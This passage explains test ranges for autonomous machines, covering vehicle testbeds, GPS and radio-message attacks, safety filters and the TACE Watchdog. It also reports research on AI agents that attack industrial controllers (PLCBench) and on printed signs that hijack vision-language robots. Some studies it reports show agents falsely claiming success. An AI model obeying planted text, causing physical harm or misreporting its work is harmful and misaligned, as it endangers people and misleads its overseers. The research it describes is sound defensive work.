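Mcity's track has real roads and traffic lights but no traffic. Filling it with human drivers would be expensive and hard to coordinate, and the drivers could not be asked to crash. *Development of an Augmented Reality Environment for Connected and Automated Vehicle Testing* (Liu and Feng, 2019) describes a system that simulates the traffic and broadcasts data about it by radio to a real Lincoln MKZ on the empty track. In one demonstration, the Lincoln stopped at a rail crossing and waited for a simulated train.

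In another test, a virtual car ran a red light as the Lincoln approached on green to turn left. One pass through the loop worked like this:

1. **Sensor reading.** A GPS receiver in the Lincoln measured the car's position.
2. **Message.** The Lincoln broadcast its position, as it did ten times a second. A roadside unit forwarded the message to the simulation computer.
3. **Simulated traffic.** The computer moved a virtual copy of the Lincoln to the matching point on its map and advanced the other traffic by one step. It then broadcast the position of the red-light runner as though that car had a radio of its own.
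4. **Control decision.** The Lincoln's software estimated when each car would reach the point where their paths crossed. If the two times were less than three seconds apart, the software chose to stop.
5. **Actuator command.** The software sent a command to the Lincoln's electronically controlled brakes.
6. **Updated physical state.** The Lincoln slowed by an amount that depended on its real brakes and the real road. The GPS receiver measured the new position, and the loop began again.

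The simulator created the red-light runner when the Lincoln reached a set point, not at a set time, so every run started under the same conditions. The traffic light was real, and the simulator copied its state.

The simulated and real roads also have to line up. Liu and Feng checked the Lincoln's virtual position against a second GPS accurate to about 2 centimetres. The two positions differed noticeably while the car braked, mainly because the roads in the simulator came from a Google Earth map that did not quite match the track.

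### What delay does to a test

A simulated car moving at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres per second. If its position reaches the real car's software 100 milliseconds late, the software places it 1.3 metres behind its true position. A simulated car ahead in the same lane then seems 1.3 metres closer than it is, which encourages early braking, while an oncoming one seems 1.3 metres further away.

The delay is hard to measure because the clocks in the car and the simulation computer may differ by milliseconds. To avoid this problem, Liu and Feng sent a message from the simulation computer to the car's radio and back, and timed the round trip on the computer's clock. It averaged 31 milliseconds with one virtual vehicle and 102 milliseconds with 100 vehicles. These figures overstate the one-way delay but leave out the time the Lincoln's driving software needs to respond. Mcity has since added a 5G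 link with a claimed delay of about 9 milliseconds, according to The Autopian.

How often the positions arrive also matters. With ten updates a second, a position can be almost 100 milliseconds old before the next one arrives, even if the radio link adds no delay. The table shows how far a car travels in each interval at 30 mph.

| Source of delay or error | Time | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
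| Mcity's 5G link, as claimed | 9 ms | 12 cm |
| Clocks that differ by 10 ms | 10 ms | 13 cm |
| Wait between updates, 50 a second | up to 20 ms | up to 27 cm |
| Mcity round trip in 2019, one virtual vehicle | 31 ms | 42 cm |
| Wait between updates, 10 a second | up to 100 ms | up to 1.3 m |
| Mcity round trip in 2019, 100 virtual vehicles | 102 ms | 1.4 m |

Software can correct much of this error. If a message includes the simulated car's speed and the time it was sent, the receiver can calculate where that car should be now. Even if the simulated car brakes hard after the message is sent, the estimate after 100 milliseconds will be wrong by only about 4 centimetres.

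The correction works only if both computers agree on the time. Cui and colleagues report that VP-AutoTest supports three methods of synchronising clocks. The Network Time Protocol, which ordinary computers use over the internet, synchronises them to within 10 milliseconds. The Precision Time Protocol is accurate to 50 billionths of a second, and satellite timing to 10 billionths. At 30 mph, a car moves less than a thousandth of a millimetre in 50 billionths of a second, so with that accuracy the clocks are no longer the main source of error.

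Prediction can't restore the lost reaction time when a simulated car pulls out unpredictably, though. The real car's software detects the move late, so the car travels further before it brakes. If the delay is 100 milliseconds and the real car overshoots by less than 1.3 metres, the range may have caused the failure.

### Drawing traffic into the camera image

When a radio message gives another car's position, the driving software skips the difficult task of detecting that car. Mcity's current platform can therefore add virtual cars to the images from the real car's front camera. Liu and colleagues explain that a tester can give the driving software these images or, as before, a list of objects and their positions.

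In their published track tests, the team sent the list to a Lincoln running Autoware. In one run, a virtual car from the west went through a red light. The Lincoln, which had a green light, physically braked but still hit the virtual car in the simulation. The test could not show whether Autoware would have recognised the other car. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation and also note that simulating human driving realistically over long periods is still difficult.

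Even the camera method needs a way into the car's software. The team also tested a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving feature and treated it as a black box, so they used physical props. A dummy car and a dummy child rode on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The team attached only a precise GPS receiver to the Tesla, which let the platforms time their movements. Virtual objects would be much easier to add in a test of an AI agent that gets all its readings through a programming interface, because the operator can alter every reading.

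### Human drivers in a mixed space

Mcity's virtual drivers are programs, but Dong and colleagues put several people into the same test with what they call a mixed digital twin. In an ordinary digital twin, every virtual object copies a real one. The mixed version also includes virtual cars with no physical counterpart, which interact with the real cars in a shared space on a cloud server. People or algorithms can control either kind of car, and the server updates the control commands 50 times a second.

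In one experiment, three physical miniature cars and five virtual cars drove in a line. Human drivers controlled four of the cars from driving simulators, and algorithms controlled the other four. One driver watched video from a miniature's on-board camera, which can't show virtual cars. This worked because the car directly ahead was physical. The other three drivers used a computer-generated view that included every car.

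The team then made the leading car brake from about 10 km/h to 1 km/h. Three collisions followed, even though the drivers knew the scenario in advance and the team had asked them to drive cautiously. Each crash involved at least one virtual car, so nothing broke. The speeds of the physical cars fluctuated more than those of the virtual ones, which the team attributes to real-world noise that simulators can't fully reproduce.

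Crashes between human drivers and automated cars are cheap to study this way, but the test involved only four drivers in slow traffic. People may also brake differently when they know that no one can get hurt. The published comparison with other testbeds classifies Mcity as purely physical, but this overlooks its augmented-reality platform. A more useful distinction is that Mcity uses a full-size car with real tyres, while the Tsinghua testbed includes several real people.

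### VP-AutoTest

VP-AutoTest combines 14 full-size automated cars with mannequins, simulated traffic and driving simulators from which people can control real or virtual vehicles. A remotely controlled vehicle with a soft foam body takes part in the riskiest scenarios.

Ordinary cars with no special equipment can also take part. According to Cui and colleagues, roadside sensors track them and the platform creates virtual copies that stay within 10 centimetres of the real positions. A car at 30 mph travels 10 centimetres in about 7 milliseconds, but the roadside units can take up to 200 milliseconds to pass on data, so the platform would have to predict the cars' movements to stay that accurate.

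Real cars can reveal problems that simulation misses. In one experiment, three physical and three virtual cars crossed a junction using a cooperative algorithm that had worked in simulation. All six got through safely, but after about four seconds one car braked suddenly in the middle of the junction. This was an emergency response to another car, which had slowed more gently than in the simulation because the real vehicles' controls put more weight on comfort. Compared with road tests, the platform reproduced the general pattern of driving but with larger fluctuations, which the team attributes mainly to delay and simplified models of the surrounding cars.

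Cui and colleagues also use the simulator to examine moments when a safety driver takes control from the software. The platform copies the scene at the moment of takeover, and the software continues to drive a virtual version of the car. In one case, a car was turning left at a T-junction when its safety driver braked to let an oncoming car pass. In the simulation, the software braked less and completed the turn first, and the oncoming car slowed to let it through.

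The team concluded that the takeover was unnecessary. But the oncoming car yielded in the simulation because of how its traffic model works, and a real driver with priority might have kept going. The method can identify takeovers that deserve a second look, but it can't prove that the safety driver was wrong.

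## How attacks are staged and recorded

An attack can enter an autonomous system through its sensors, its radio links, the controller that drives the machine, the learned model that interprets the sensor data, or the text that an AI agent reads. The farmer's irrigation system could be attacked in all five ways. Someone could soak a moisture probe, forge the probe's radio messages, log in to the pump controller, show the field camera a pattern that its software mistakes for dry soil, or put up a sign telling the agent to open every valve.

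To reproduce an attack like this, a range needs a legal way to carry it out, a way to start each run from the same conditions, and records that connect the flooded field to the forged message.

### False satellite signals

Attacks on satellite navigation are hard to stage legally because false signals can also reach aircraft and ambulances. Murray (2019), in *Legal GNSS Spoofing and its Effects on Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that US law forbids broadcasting such signals without an experimental licence or a waiver, but allows tests inside a sealed cage that blocks radio waves. Defense Advancement's *New Test Facility for GPS-Jamming Protection* describes a larger enclosure in Britain, a shielded hangar at Boscombe Down that is due to open in 2026 and will keep jamming tests from disturbing emergency services and air traffic control.

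Shielded cages are rarely big enough for a car to drive at speed, so a team at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas built a device that mounts at the car's antenna. It receives the real GPS signal, alters it and sends it to the car's receiver over a frequency band that US rules leave open for low-power use. On a test track, engineers shifted the car's course by 10 metres and drove it off the road, according to the institute's *SwRI develops system to legally test GPS spoofing vulnerabilities in automated vehicles* (2019).

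The effect of the attack depended on what the car was doing. When the engineers falsified its speed on a straight road, nothing happened at first, because the car measured its speed from its wheels. During a turn, the same kind of attack made the car turn too far and leave the road. The log therefore has to timestamp the false signal and the car's manoeuvre with the same clock.

Murray's team set the car to follow satellite waypoints, whereas most automated vehicles combine several sensors. The device also gives the tester full control of the receiver, so the tester does not have to overpower the real signal from a distance. The test measures the damage from a successful attack but provides little evidence of how easily an attacker could succeed.

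Open-air tests fill some of that gap. Norway can hold Jammertest on Andøya because mountains shield the mainland and the nearest neighbour to the west is about 1,000 kilometres away. *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the organisers, explains how they keep the tests repeatable. A public catalogue describes the transmissions, and a plan sets the time and place of each one. Afterwards, participants receive an official log that includes any departures from the plan, so a team whose drone drifted can look up what the organisers were transmitting at that moment.

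The organisers don't collect information about participants' weaknesses and rely on teams to publish their findings. A company has little reason to announce that its receiver failed, so the public record probably makes equipment look more robust than it is. A pass or fail result also doesn't show how much effort an attack took, so the team behind the Belgian drone range CyTEF suggested in its final presentation to ESA that the time and power needed should be measured.

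### False safety messages

Sending fake braking warnings to cars on a public road would be irresponsible. In *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)*, Ukkusuri, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) instead simulated the effects of false messages on traffic. The team, led by Purdue University and including Clemson University, also used real radio equipment to find out when a flood of messages overwhelms a receiver.

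In the traffic simulation, the attacker recorded genuine emergency warnings and replayed them when a connected car later entered the same stretch of road. A replayed warning is genuine apart from its timing, so checking only the sender's identity won't catch it. The car braked abruptly for a danger that did not exist, and its speed then fluctuated. Nine simulated human drivers behind it also had to slow down.

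The team plotted the cars' speed and acceleration with and without the attack. A queue of cars can also slow down for ordinary reasons, so the comparison is needed to tie the disturbance to the messages. The evidence is thin, because the report shows one simplified scenario and leaves systematic measurement over repeated runs to future work.

In another attack, the team multiplied by 10,000 the penalty that the navigation software assigned to the main crossings into Manhattan, then simulated 200 trips from Kennedy airport. Most cars still arrived, and the team concluded that the attack would not cause significant delays. The simulation covered only one route, and the result might be different in rush-hour traffic.

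For the flooding test, the team used three vehicle-radio devices at Clemson's testbed to represent a car, a roadside unit and an attacker. The roadside unit started falling behind at about 500 messages a second and lost messages at 1,000. The Lincoln at Mcity sent ten messages a second, so 500 is roughly what 50 ordinary connected cars would send. The devices communicated over a local network instead of by radio, so the test measured how much the receiver could process but did not include radio congestion.

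The flood also left gaps in the message log, because the logging program ran on the receiver under attack and could not record every message at 1,000 a second. The team had a separate tool for capturing network traffic to check the log against, much as the Georgia motor testbed kept its sensor readings off the network under attack.

### Industrial controllers and PLCBench

The pumps and heaters in a factory are controlled by programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that read sensors, run a control program and send new commands many times a second. On a range, testers can attack these controllers in a hardware-in-the-loop test, on a network with no route to the outside world. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test to find out whether AI agents could cause physical harm once they had network access to a controller.

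In one study, researchers bought controllers from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi and connected each to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heated process, a combined mixing and heating process, and a set of four linked tanks. Five language models attacked all 16 combinations three times each, for a total of 240 runs. Each agent knew the controller's address, what the process did and which harmful state to bring about. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which stored values mattered, within 100 actions and one hour.

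Before each run, the range restored the controller and the process to the same starting state and read the values back to check them. The run did not start if they were wrong. The range then recorded the agent's actions, the network traffic, the values in the controller and, ten times a second, the state of the simulated plant. A program applied fixed rules to these records to determine how far each agent got. It ignored the agents' own statements, since an agent can mistakenly report that it has flooded a tank when it has changed an irrelevant number.

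| Stage reached | Evidence the range required | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the service | A response that identified the controller's service | 191 |
| Read data | Valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value | The controller accepted the change | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the plant | The value was on a list fixed in advance | 137 |
| Disturbed the plant | Warning condition lasted 5 seconds | 115 |
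| Reached the harmful goal | Full condition lasted 30 seconds | 75 |

Almost every agent that could read from a controller could also change it, because the team had deliberately left the laboratory controllers writable. However, 62 of the 137 runs that changed a relevant value did not reach the harmful goal, often because the control program counteracted the change. In the heated process, for example, the agent had to hold the temperature above 130°C for 30 seconds, but a safety trip forced cooling once it exceeded 135°C.

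Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs, on two controllers and three processes, and gave the attacking agents more detail about the plant's physical state and control loops. Among runs that changed a relevant value, the share that reached the harmful goal rose from 44.2% to 64.0%, but the agents were no better at finding or reading the controllers. Plant engineers need the same detailed readings to do their jobs, so Zhou and colleagues recommend that access to them should not automatically include permission to change anything.

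The plant might have overheated by itself, so the time order of the four logs can't prove that an agent caused the harm. To rule this out, the team first ran every combination for an hour with no attacker, and none reached even the warning condition. They also ran a script written with inside knowledge of each controller, and it reached the harmful goal on all 16. So when an agent failed, the team knew the goal had been achievable.

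All 60 runs on a software copy of the controllers changed a relevant value, compared with 57.1% of runs on real controllers, mainly because the copy used one common protocol instead of four. After that point, success rates were similar, at 50.0% on the copy and 54.7% on the real controllers. A range that relies on software copies could therefore make breaking in look too easy. The plant was simulated in both cases, and no human operator was there to step in.

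### Learned models and printed signs

Attacks on a learned model usually change what the camera sees rather than the software. For years, researchers have fooled image classifiers with printed patches and specially made objects. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) extends this to models that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. It presents one attack that works on several model designs, which the team checked on real robots. A range can easily repeat these attacks legally, because the equipment can be as simple as a printed sheet fixed in a marked place.

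Signs can also carry written attacks, because an AI agent that reads text in its surroundings may treat a notice on the wall as an instruction, even though it didn't come from the user. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) separates this from attacks that alter the user's own instruction. The researchers put the hostile text directly into the agent's list of observations, bypassing the camera. They describe their success rates as an upper bound, because an agent using a real camera would sometimes misread the sign.

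In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table of plastic fruit and vegetables beside three coloured baskets, with a real printed note in a fixed position. They then asked a model which item a robot arm should put in which basket. Some notes were worded as system updates or safety rules. Across 5,670 trials, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. None of these models is recent.

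Attacks against Gemini succeeded 41.2% of the time when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, about twice as often as with the simplest command. Covering all the text in the image stopped every attack, but it would also stop a robot from reading the label on a medicine bottle.

The team included a harmless note, "Have a nice day!", to check that the model was responding to the notes' wording and not to the paper itself. They also recorded the model's explanation for each choice. The explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, which makes them a useful lead for an investigator. But the team found these mentions by keyword search, and a model's explanation may not give the real reason for its choice, so the comparison with the harmless note is better evidence of what caused the choice.

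In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how signs affected GPT-4o's commands to a small robot vehicle when another robot blocked its path. The correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the vehicle to proceed 4.28% of the time. When the other robot carried a printed sign telling the vehicle to proceed, the rate rose to 87.76%. GPT-4o recognized the sign's text and identified a possible collision, but still gave the command to proceed.

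The team calculated these rates from photographs taken in different lighting and positions, so the rates count commands, not crashes. In a separate flight simulation, the drone acted on the model's choices. It always chose a clear rooftop at first, but after the team put a sign reading "Safe to land" on a roof covered in debris, it went to that roof in 92% of runs.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

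The logs described so far record a machine's inputs and outputs, which may not explain why a correct brake command arrived half a second late. An attack could have kept the processor busy, or one program might have waited for another. The WUSTL Computer Security & Privacy Laboratory's *Open Platform for Cyber Physical System Research* describes tools for investigating such problems, which record when the processor ran each task, what the operating system was doing, and when the robot's programs called one another. The laboratory has demonstrated attacks on real machines, including a wheeled robot and a humanoid.

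An operator who can repeat a scenario can test possible causes directly. *ROCAS* (2024), a method for analysing self-driving accidents, reruns a crash with different software settings and physical conditions to narrow down which of them matter. If removing a false message prevents the crash, the message is a likely cause. The scenario must behave the same way each time, which is much easier to arrange in a simulator than on a wet track.

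*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a method for ranking the possible causes of an incident from its recording alone, for cases where the test cannot be repeated. A ranking is weaker evidence than a repeated test, but it may be all that is available after a real vehicle has hit something. The paper also cites Timperley and colleagues' study of 221 robot software bugs, which found that failures often involved several programs even when the repair was in a single file. A range that records only the program under attack could therefore easily miss the fault.

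### HACMS

Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran attacks on the same aircraft before and after engineers rebuilt the aircraft's software. The programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), used a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a two-tonne helicopter that can fly itself. The engineers used formal methods, in which they write down exactly what a program must do and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code complies.

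The red team had far more help than most criminals would. According to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, it could read the source code, attended design meetings, and tested the aircraft at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into the original quadcopter in several ways and into the original helicopter within an hour.

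The engineers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. On both aircraft, the computer that communicates with the ground now ran seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof that it keeps programs apart. Ordinary camera software stayed on board in a separate compartment.

The red team then spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA let the team run any code inside the camera compartment, but the team couldn't get out of it. The engineers eventually repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board. One attack came from a tampered maintenance device plugged into a USB port, and another from camera software that tried to change the helicopter's route. Neither succeeded against the upgraded software.

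In August 2021, DARPA invited people at the hacker conference DEF CON to attack the quadcopter. They also failed, according to a mailing-list post by Gernot (2021), who celebrated the result as a victory for seL4. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since run unmodified mission software for a group of drones on seL4 in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation.

### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack is evidence of security only if the attack could have worked, since a broken attack tool or a loose cable can also make it fail. HACMS checked for this by flying the quadcopter with both its old and new software. The attackers took complete control of the old version, and the same attacks failed against the new one. PLCBench used a script with inside knowledge for a similar purpose.

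The attacker's skill matters just as much. In PLCBench, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 made a total of 72 attempts on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers and never read any data, while GPT 5.5 reached the harmful goal in 15 of its 24 attempts on the same controllers. An operator who had tested with only the first three models might have declared both controllers safe.

Small changes to a sign can turn a failed attack into a successful one. In one of Burbano and colleagues' examples, a sign reading "Proceed" failed to move a self-driving model that had stopped for pedestrians, but the same word in slightly different colours worked. In their drone-landing tests on GPT-4o, plain signs succeeded 25.5% of the time and signs with optimised colours 72.75%. Testing only plain signs would have made the drone look much safer than it was.

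A report of a failed attack should say how long the red team had, what it knew about the system and which kinds of attack it tried. Six weeks of failed attempts by professionals with the source code is strong evidence that a system is secure, but only against the attacks they thought of. In its final report on HACMS, the red team wrote that the aircraft resisted "most forms of attack".

A proof can cover every possible input, including those no red team would try. Darren Cofer, one of the HACMS engineers, told Aviation Today (*Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017) that the proof was the programme's important result. He also said it showed that the systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. That goes further than his team's own paper, which assumes that attackers can always jam the radio and that every command from an authorised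 user is legitimate, even one that crashes the aircraft.

The proof therefore does not cover stolen or hijacked authority. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes earlier drone defences as protecting against either a compromised ground station or compromised onboard software, but not both, and proposes adding a program that monitors the drone's behaviour in flight. Delegated control raises the same problem. The farmer's agent is an authorised user of the pumps, so a controller that met the HACMS requirements would carry out the agent's order to flood the field.

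## How a range stays safe while it runs an untrusted controller

Even a secure controller obeys an authorised agent, so the operator of a range needs protection that works whatever the agent commands. Some of this protection can come from the machine and the barriers around it, and some from software that checks each command before it reaches the motors.

### Weak machines, fences and stops

The simplest protection is to use a machine that can't do much damage, so RoboChallenge prefers robot arms that limit their own force, and the Tongji platform uses a foam-bodied car in its riskiest scenarios. The Robotarium's first robots weighed 60 grams and moved at up to 10 centimetres a second. At that speed, each had about as much energy as a one-gram paper clip dropped from 3 centimetres. Newer ones are about 11 centimetres across and reach 20 centimetres a second, according to *Modelling and Control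 of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), so they need 16 seconds to cross their 3.2-metre arena at top speed.

A weak machine can't reproduce how hard a truck brakes, so some tests need larger machines, which operators fence in. A physical fence stops a vehicle whatever its software does. A geofence, which is a boundary set in software, works only while the position measurement is accurate, but it is often the only practical fence for an aircraft.

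An emergency stop cuts the power or applies the brakes. This suits a robot arm, but an aircraft that loses its engine comes down, and an irrigation valve without a spring may stay open. The operator therefore has to define a safe state for each machine in advance.

In *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016), Pickem, Wang and colleagues write that some early remote laboratories relied on soft joints or on a person in the room who could halt the robot. They point out that when a laboratory runs around the clock, even a small chance of collision in each experiment makes a collision nearly certain. If one experiment in 1,000 ended in a crash, a laboratory that ran 3,400 experiments a year would have about a 97% chance of at least one crash that year.

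Software can monitor every command without fatigue and intervene partially or fully. A safety filter leaves the untrusted controller in charge and changes only the unsafe part of its command. A backup controller is a simpler, trusted program that takes full control, for example by flying a drone in circles over an empty field.

### The control barrier function

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, which limits how fast a machine may approach danger. Engineers first choose a function h(x), where x is the state of the machine, such as its position. They define h so that it is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

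dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. In words, h may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more and more slowly as the machine nears the edge.

Suppose a robot driving straight at a wall must stay at least 0.5 metres away. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, then h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at v metres per second, dh/dt = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γh. With γ at 1 per second, the speed limits are as follows.

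| Distance from wall | h | Fastest approach allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.7 m | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 m | Must back away at 0.1 m/s or more |

A robot that always drives as fast as the rule allows takes two seconds to get from 2 metres to 0.7 metres. After five seconds it is still a centimetre outside the margin. In general, the condition guarantees that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h never reaches zero if it starts positive. Engineers call the safe region "forward invariant" because a machine that starts inside it stays inside.

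The value of γ determines how late the robot may brake. If γ were 5 per second, the robot could approach at 7.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, but it would then have to brake at 37.5 metres per second squared to keep to the rule, about five times as hard as a car's emergency stop. The operator must therefore choose a γ that requires no more braking than the robot can deliver.

The wall rule limits only motion towards the wall. If a user asks for 0.6 metres per second towards the wall and 0.8 along it from 0.7 metres away, the filter can cut the speed towards the wall to 0.2 and leave the speed along it unchanged, whereas an emergency stop would cancel both.

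### How the Robotarium corrects a user's command

The Robotarium applies this idea to every pair of robots. Pickem, Wang and colleagues define h as the square of the distance between two robots minus the square of the minimum allowed distance. They add similar conditions for the arena's walls.

The user's program runs on the Robotarium's server and requests a velocity for each robot. The filter then looks for the velocities closest to the request that satisfy every condition and the speed limits. It measures closeness by summing the squared differences between the requested and allowed velocities across all the robots. The resulting problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. If the request is already safe, the filter passes it through unchanged.

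For example, suppose two robots are 20 centimetres apart and must stay at least 8 centimetres apart, with γ again at 1 per second. The condition then limits their closing speed to 8.4 centimetres a second. If the user sends the robots towards each other at 10 centimetres a second each, the filter slows each to 4.2 centimetres a second.

If only one of the two robots is moving, the filter still splits the correction equally between them. It slows the moving robot to 9.2 centimetres a second and makes the stationary one back away at 0.8 centimetres a second, although the user never told that robot to move.

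Magnus Egerstedt of Georgia Tech, who founded the Robotarium, said in a 2020 talk about its history that ordinary collision avoidance would not have worked. A common method pushes robots apart with a force that grows as they get closer, and in a crowded arena the force becomes too large. The safety filter also has to work without knowing what the user's program is trying to do. Egerstedt recalled that users broke many robots in the early months, including flying ones that fell out of the air.

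Checking every pair of robots takes longer as the group grows, because 10 robots make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. *The Robotarium: A remotely accessible swarm robotics research testbed* reports that one computer needed 5.6 milliseconds for 10 robots and 78 milliseconds for 100, which is too slow because the overhead camera updates positions every 33 milliseconds. If each robot considers only its neighbours within 20 centimetres, of which there can be at most 26, the calculation takes 5.4 milliseconds per robot in a group of 100.

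Users can ask to run without the filter if their program does well enough in simulation. The early system simulated each program 50 times with random errors in the robots' movements, starting positions and camera readings. It added up the energy robots lost in collisions and compared the total with a damage limit, both for each robot and for the whole group, so a few light bumps were acceptable.

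Wilson and colleagues report that 0.76% of the 3,402 experiments submitted to the Robotarium in one year of autonomous operation failed in a way that needed a person to fix. That is about 26 experiments, or one every two weeks. The figure includes all such failures, so it doesn't show how many were collisions, and it leaves out harmless bumps that nobody had to clear up. The Robotarium was probably still running experiments in 2026, because *Density-Driven Area Coverage for Nonholonomic Multi-Robot Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2026) reports a test there with five robots.

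The filter protects the robots but not the server, which Egerstedt said had suffered several cyberattacks. Isolating the submitted software is a separate task.

### TACE

An aircraft can't stop and wait in mid-air, so the US military uses a backup controller when it tests autonomous aircraft. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments), which sits between the computer that makes the decisions and the autopilot that flies the aircraft. Its monitoring program, the Watchdog, runs on board.

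Before a flight, the test director sets the limits and the response to each violation. The limits can include forbidden areas, a minimum distance from other vehicles and a maximum bank angle (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015, *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance*). The director or the range safety officer can add a forbidden area during the flight.

If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog cuts off the autonomous software and commands the autopilot directly. According to an Air Force captain quoted in Thuloweit (2019), *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*, the aircraft then circles at a safe location chosen in advance. Losing contact with the ground triggers the same response. Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues (2018), in *Taming the Terminator*, add that the test director can then end or resume the test, and that a human pilot must always be able to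 fly the aircraft by remote control.

Because the Watchdog is on board, it still works when the radio link fails. While the link is up, the system sends safety messages before sensor data and status reports. An emergency stop therefore waits for at most one other message to finish.

The Air Force tested TACE on progressively faster aircraft. In February 2019, it used a small, hand-launched drone at Edwards Air Force Base in California. That July, it used a jet about 12 feet long that could fly at about 250 knots, compared with 30 knots for the drone, according to Casem in *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*. Engineers planned to let the jet fly itself out of bounds so that TACE would have to bring it back.

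A faster aircraft needs much more room to turn. In a level turn at a 30-degree bank, the radius is about 42 metres at 30 knots and about 2.9 kilometres at 250 knots. If the Watchdog acted only when a jet at 250 knots reached the edge of the range, the jet would leave the range while turning, so the director has to draw the software boundary well inside the real one.

In July 2023, engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida programmed an Osprey MK III drone to cross its boundary. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?*, which covers five flights totalling 2.7 hours, reports that a safeguard called the Watchdog disconnected the autonomous software each time. The article concludes that the drone's AI "made the right decision", but because the Watchdog had intervened, the flights are evidence about the safeguard, not the AI's judgement.

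In August 2023, Johns Hopkins APL announced that it was supplying TACE to an Air Force programme for evaluating companies' autonomous aircraft software quickly and cheaply. The public accounts of TACE, which come mainly from its developers and the Air Force, describe successful interventions but don't give a rate for missed or unnecessary ones.

Needless interventions can also be dangerous. Sandboxx reports that F-16 pilots used to switch off a system that prevents crashes into the ground, because it sometimes pulled the aircraft up to avoid obstacles that weren't there. A range operator tired of false alarms might do the same.

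### Checking a language model's code before it runs

A language model can take seconds to answer, which is too slow for steering a drone around a tree. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which the model sets goals for a faster conventional controller, while safety filters check what reaches the machine. On the farm, the model would set a target for soil moisture and a conventional controller would work the valves, keeping the last target if the model failed to answer. They say that the field still lacks proofs that such combinations remain stable.

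At Duke University, a language model went further and wrote the control code for a physics experiment. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, gave an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 access to a trapped-ion laboratory, where electric fields hold charged particles in place and lasers control them. A bad script could damage the apparatus, so each one had to pass through a gate:

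1. **Screening.** A program searches the script for forbidden commands, such as those that would give it access to the host computer.
2. **Simulation.** A separate computer runs the script on simulated instruments and lists every operation it would perform.
3. **Limits.** The gate compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with limits that the operator has set for that device.
4. **Authorisation.** If everything is within the limits, the gate issues a token that is valid for that exact request and only once.

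The gate blocks any script that exceeds a limit. If a script uses a device the operator hasn't listed, or the simulator is unavailable, the gate blocks the script and refers it to a person. Operations that could cause irreversible damage always need a person's approval. Every request and decision goes into an append-only log. No language model takes part in the gate's decisions, so a persuasive explanation from the agent can't influence them.

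The team gave the agent no access to the most hazardous equipment. The gate rejects any script that operates the vacuum chamber's oxygen inlet valve, and the oven that supplies atoms to the trap is not connected to the agent.

Wang and colleagues then ran 1,932 scripts and about 250 other tests against their gate. It rejected every direct attempt to push a device past its limit and approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in the set. Some scripts written to evade the checks got through. The team designed the gate to catch an agent's honest mistakes and says that resisting a determined attacker will require further work. One planned change is to replace the list of forbidden commands with a list of permitted ones.

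The agent built five routine calibration experiments from short instructions and facts about the equipment, and four worked without further advice. For the fifth, which cools the ions' motion, the operator told it to take more measurements and asked for a faster sequence. The agent shortened the sequence from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

The agent struggled more with magnetic interference from the 60-hertz mains supply, which it had to cancel by sending a matching waveform to a coil. Adjusting the waveform's overall strength and timing helped a lot at first. But the coil and its amplifier shift each frequency in the interference by a different amount, so no single timing could cancel them all. The agent kept adjusting the same two settings and repeatedly declared that it had finished.

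The operator had to tell it to correct each frequency separately. The operator also chose a better measure of success and spotted curve fits that would have overstated the results. With this help, the time before the ion's signal collapsed rose from about 0.18 to about 1.5 milliseconds.

Afterwards, the team gave the same model the individual problems in fresh conversations, and it solved them. Wang and colleagues suggest that its long record of earlier attempts had kept it stuck on one approach, though they caution that this comes from a single campaign. Whoever posed the problems afresh had also already identified the right question, which the agent had failed to do.

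The gate could not have helped, because all of this was within the hardware limits. Similarly, a limit of 20 cubic metres of water would prevent a flood, but the farmer could not use it to check whether the agent was watering the right field.

### When the filter has the wrong picture

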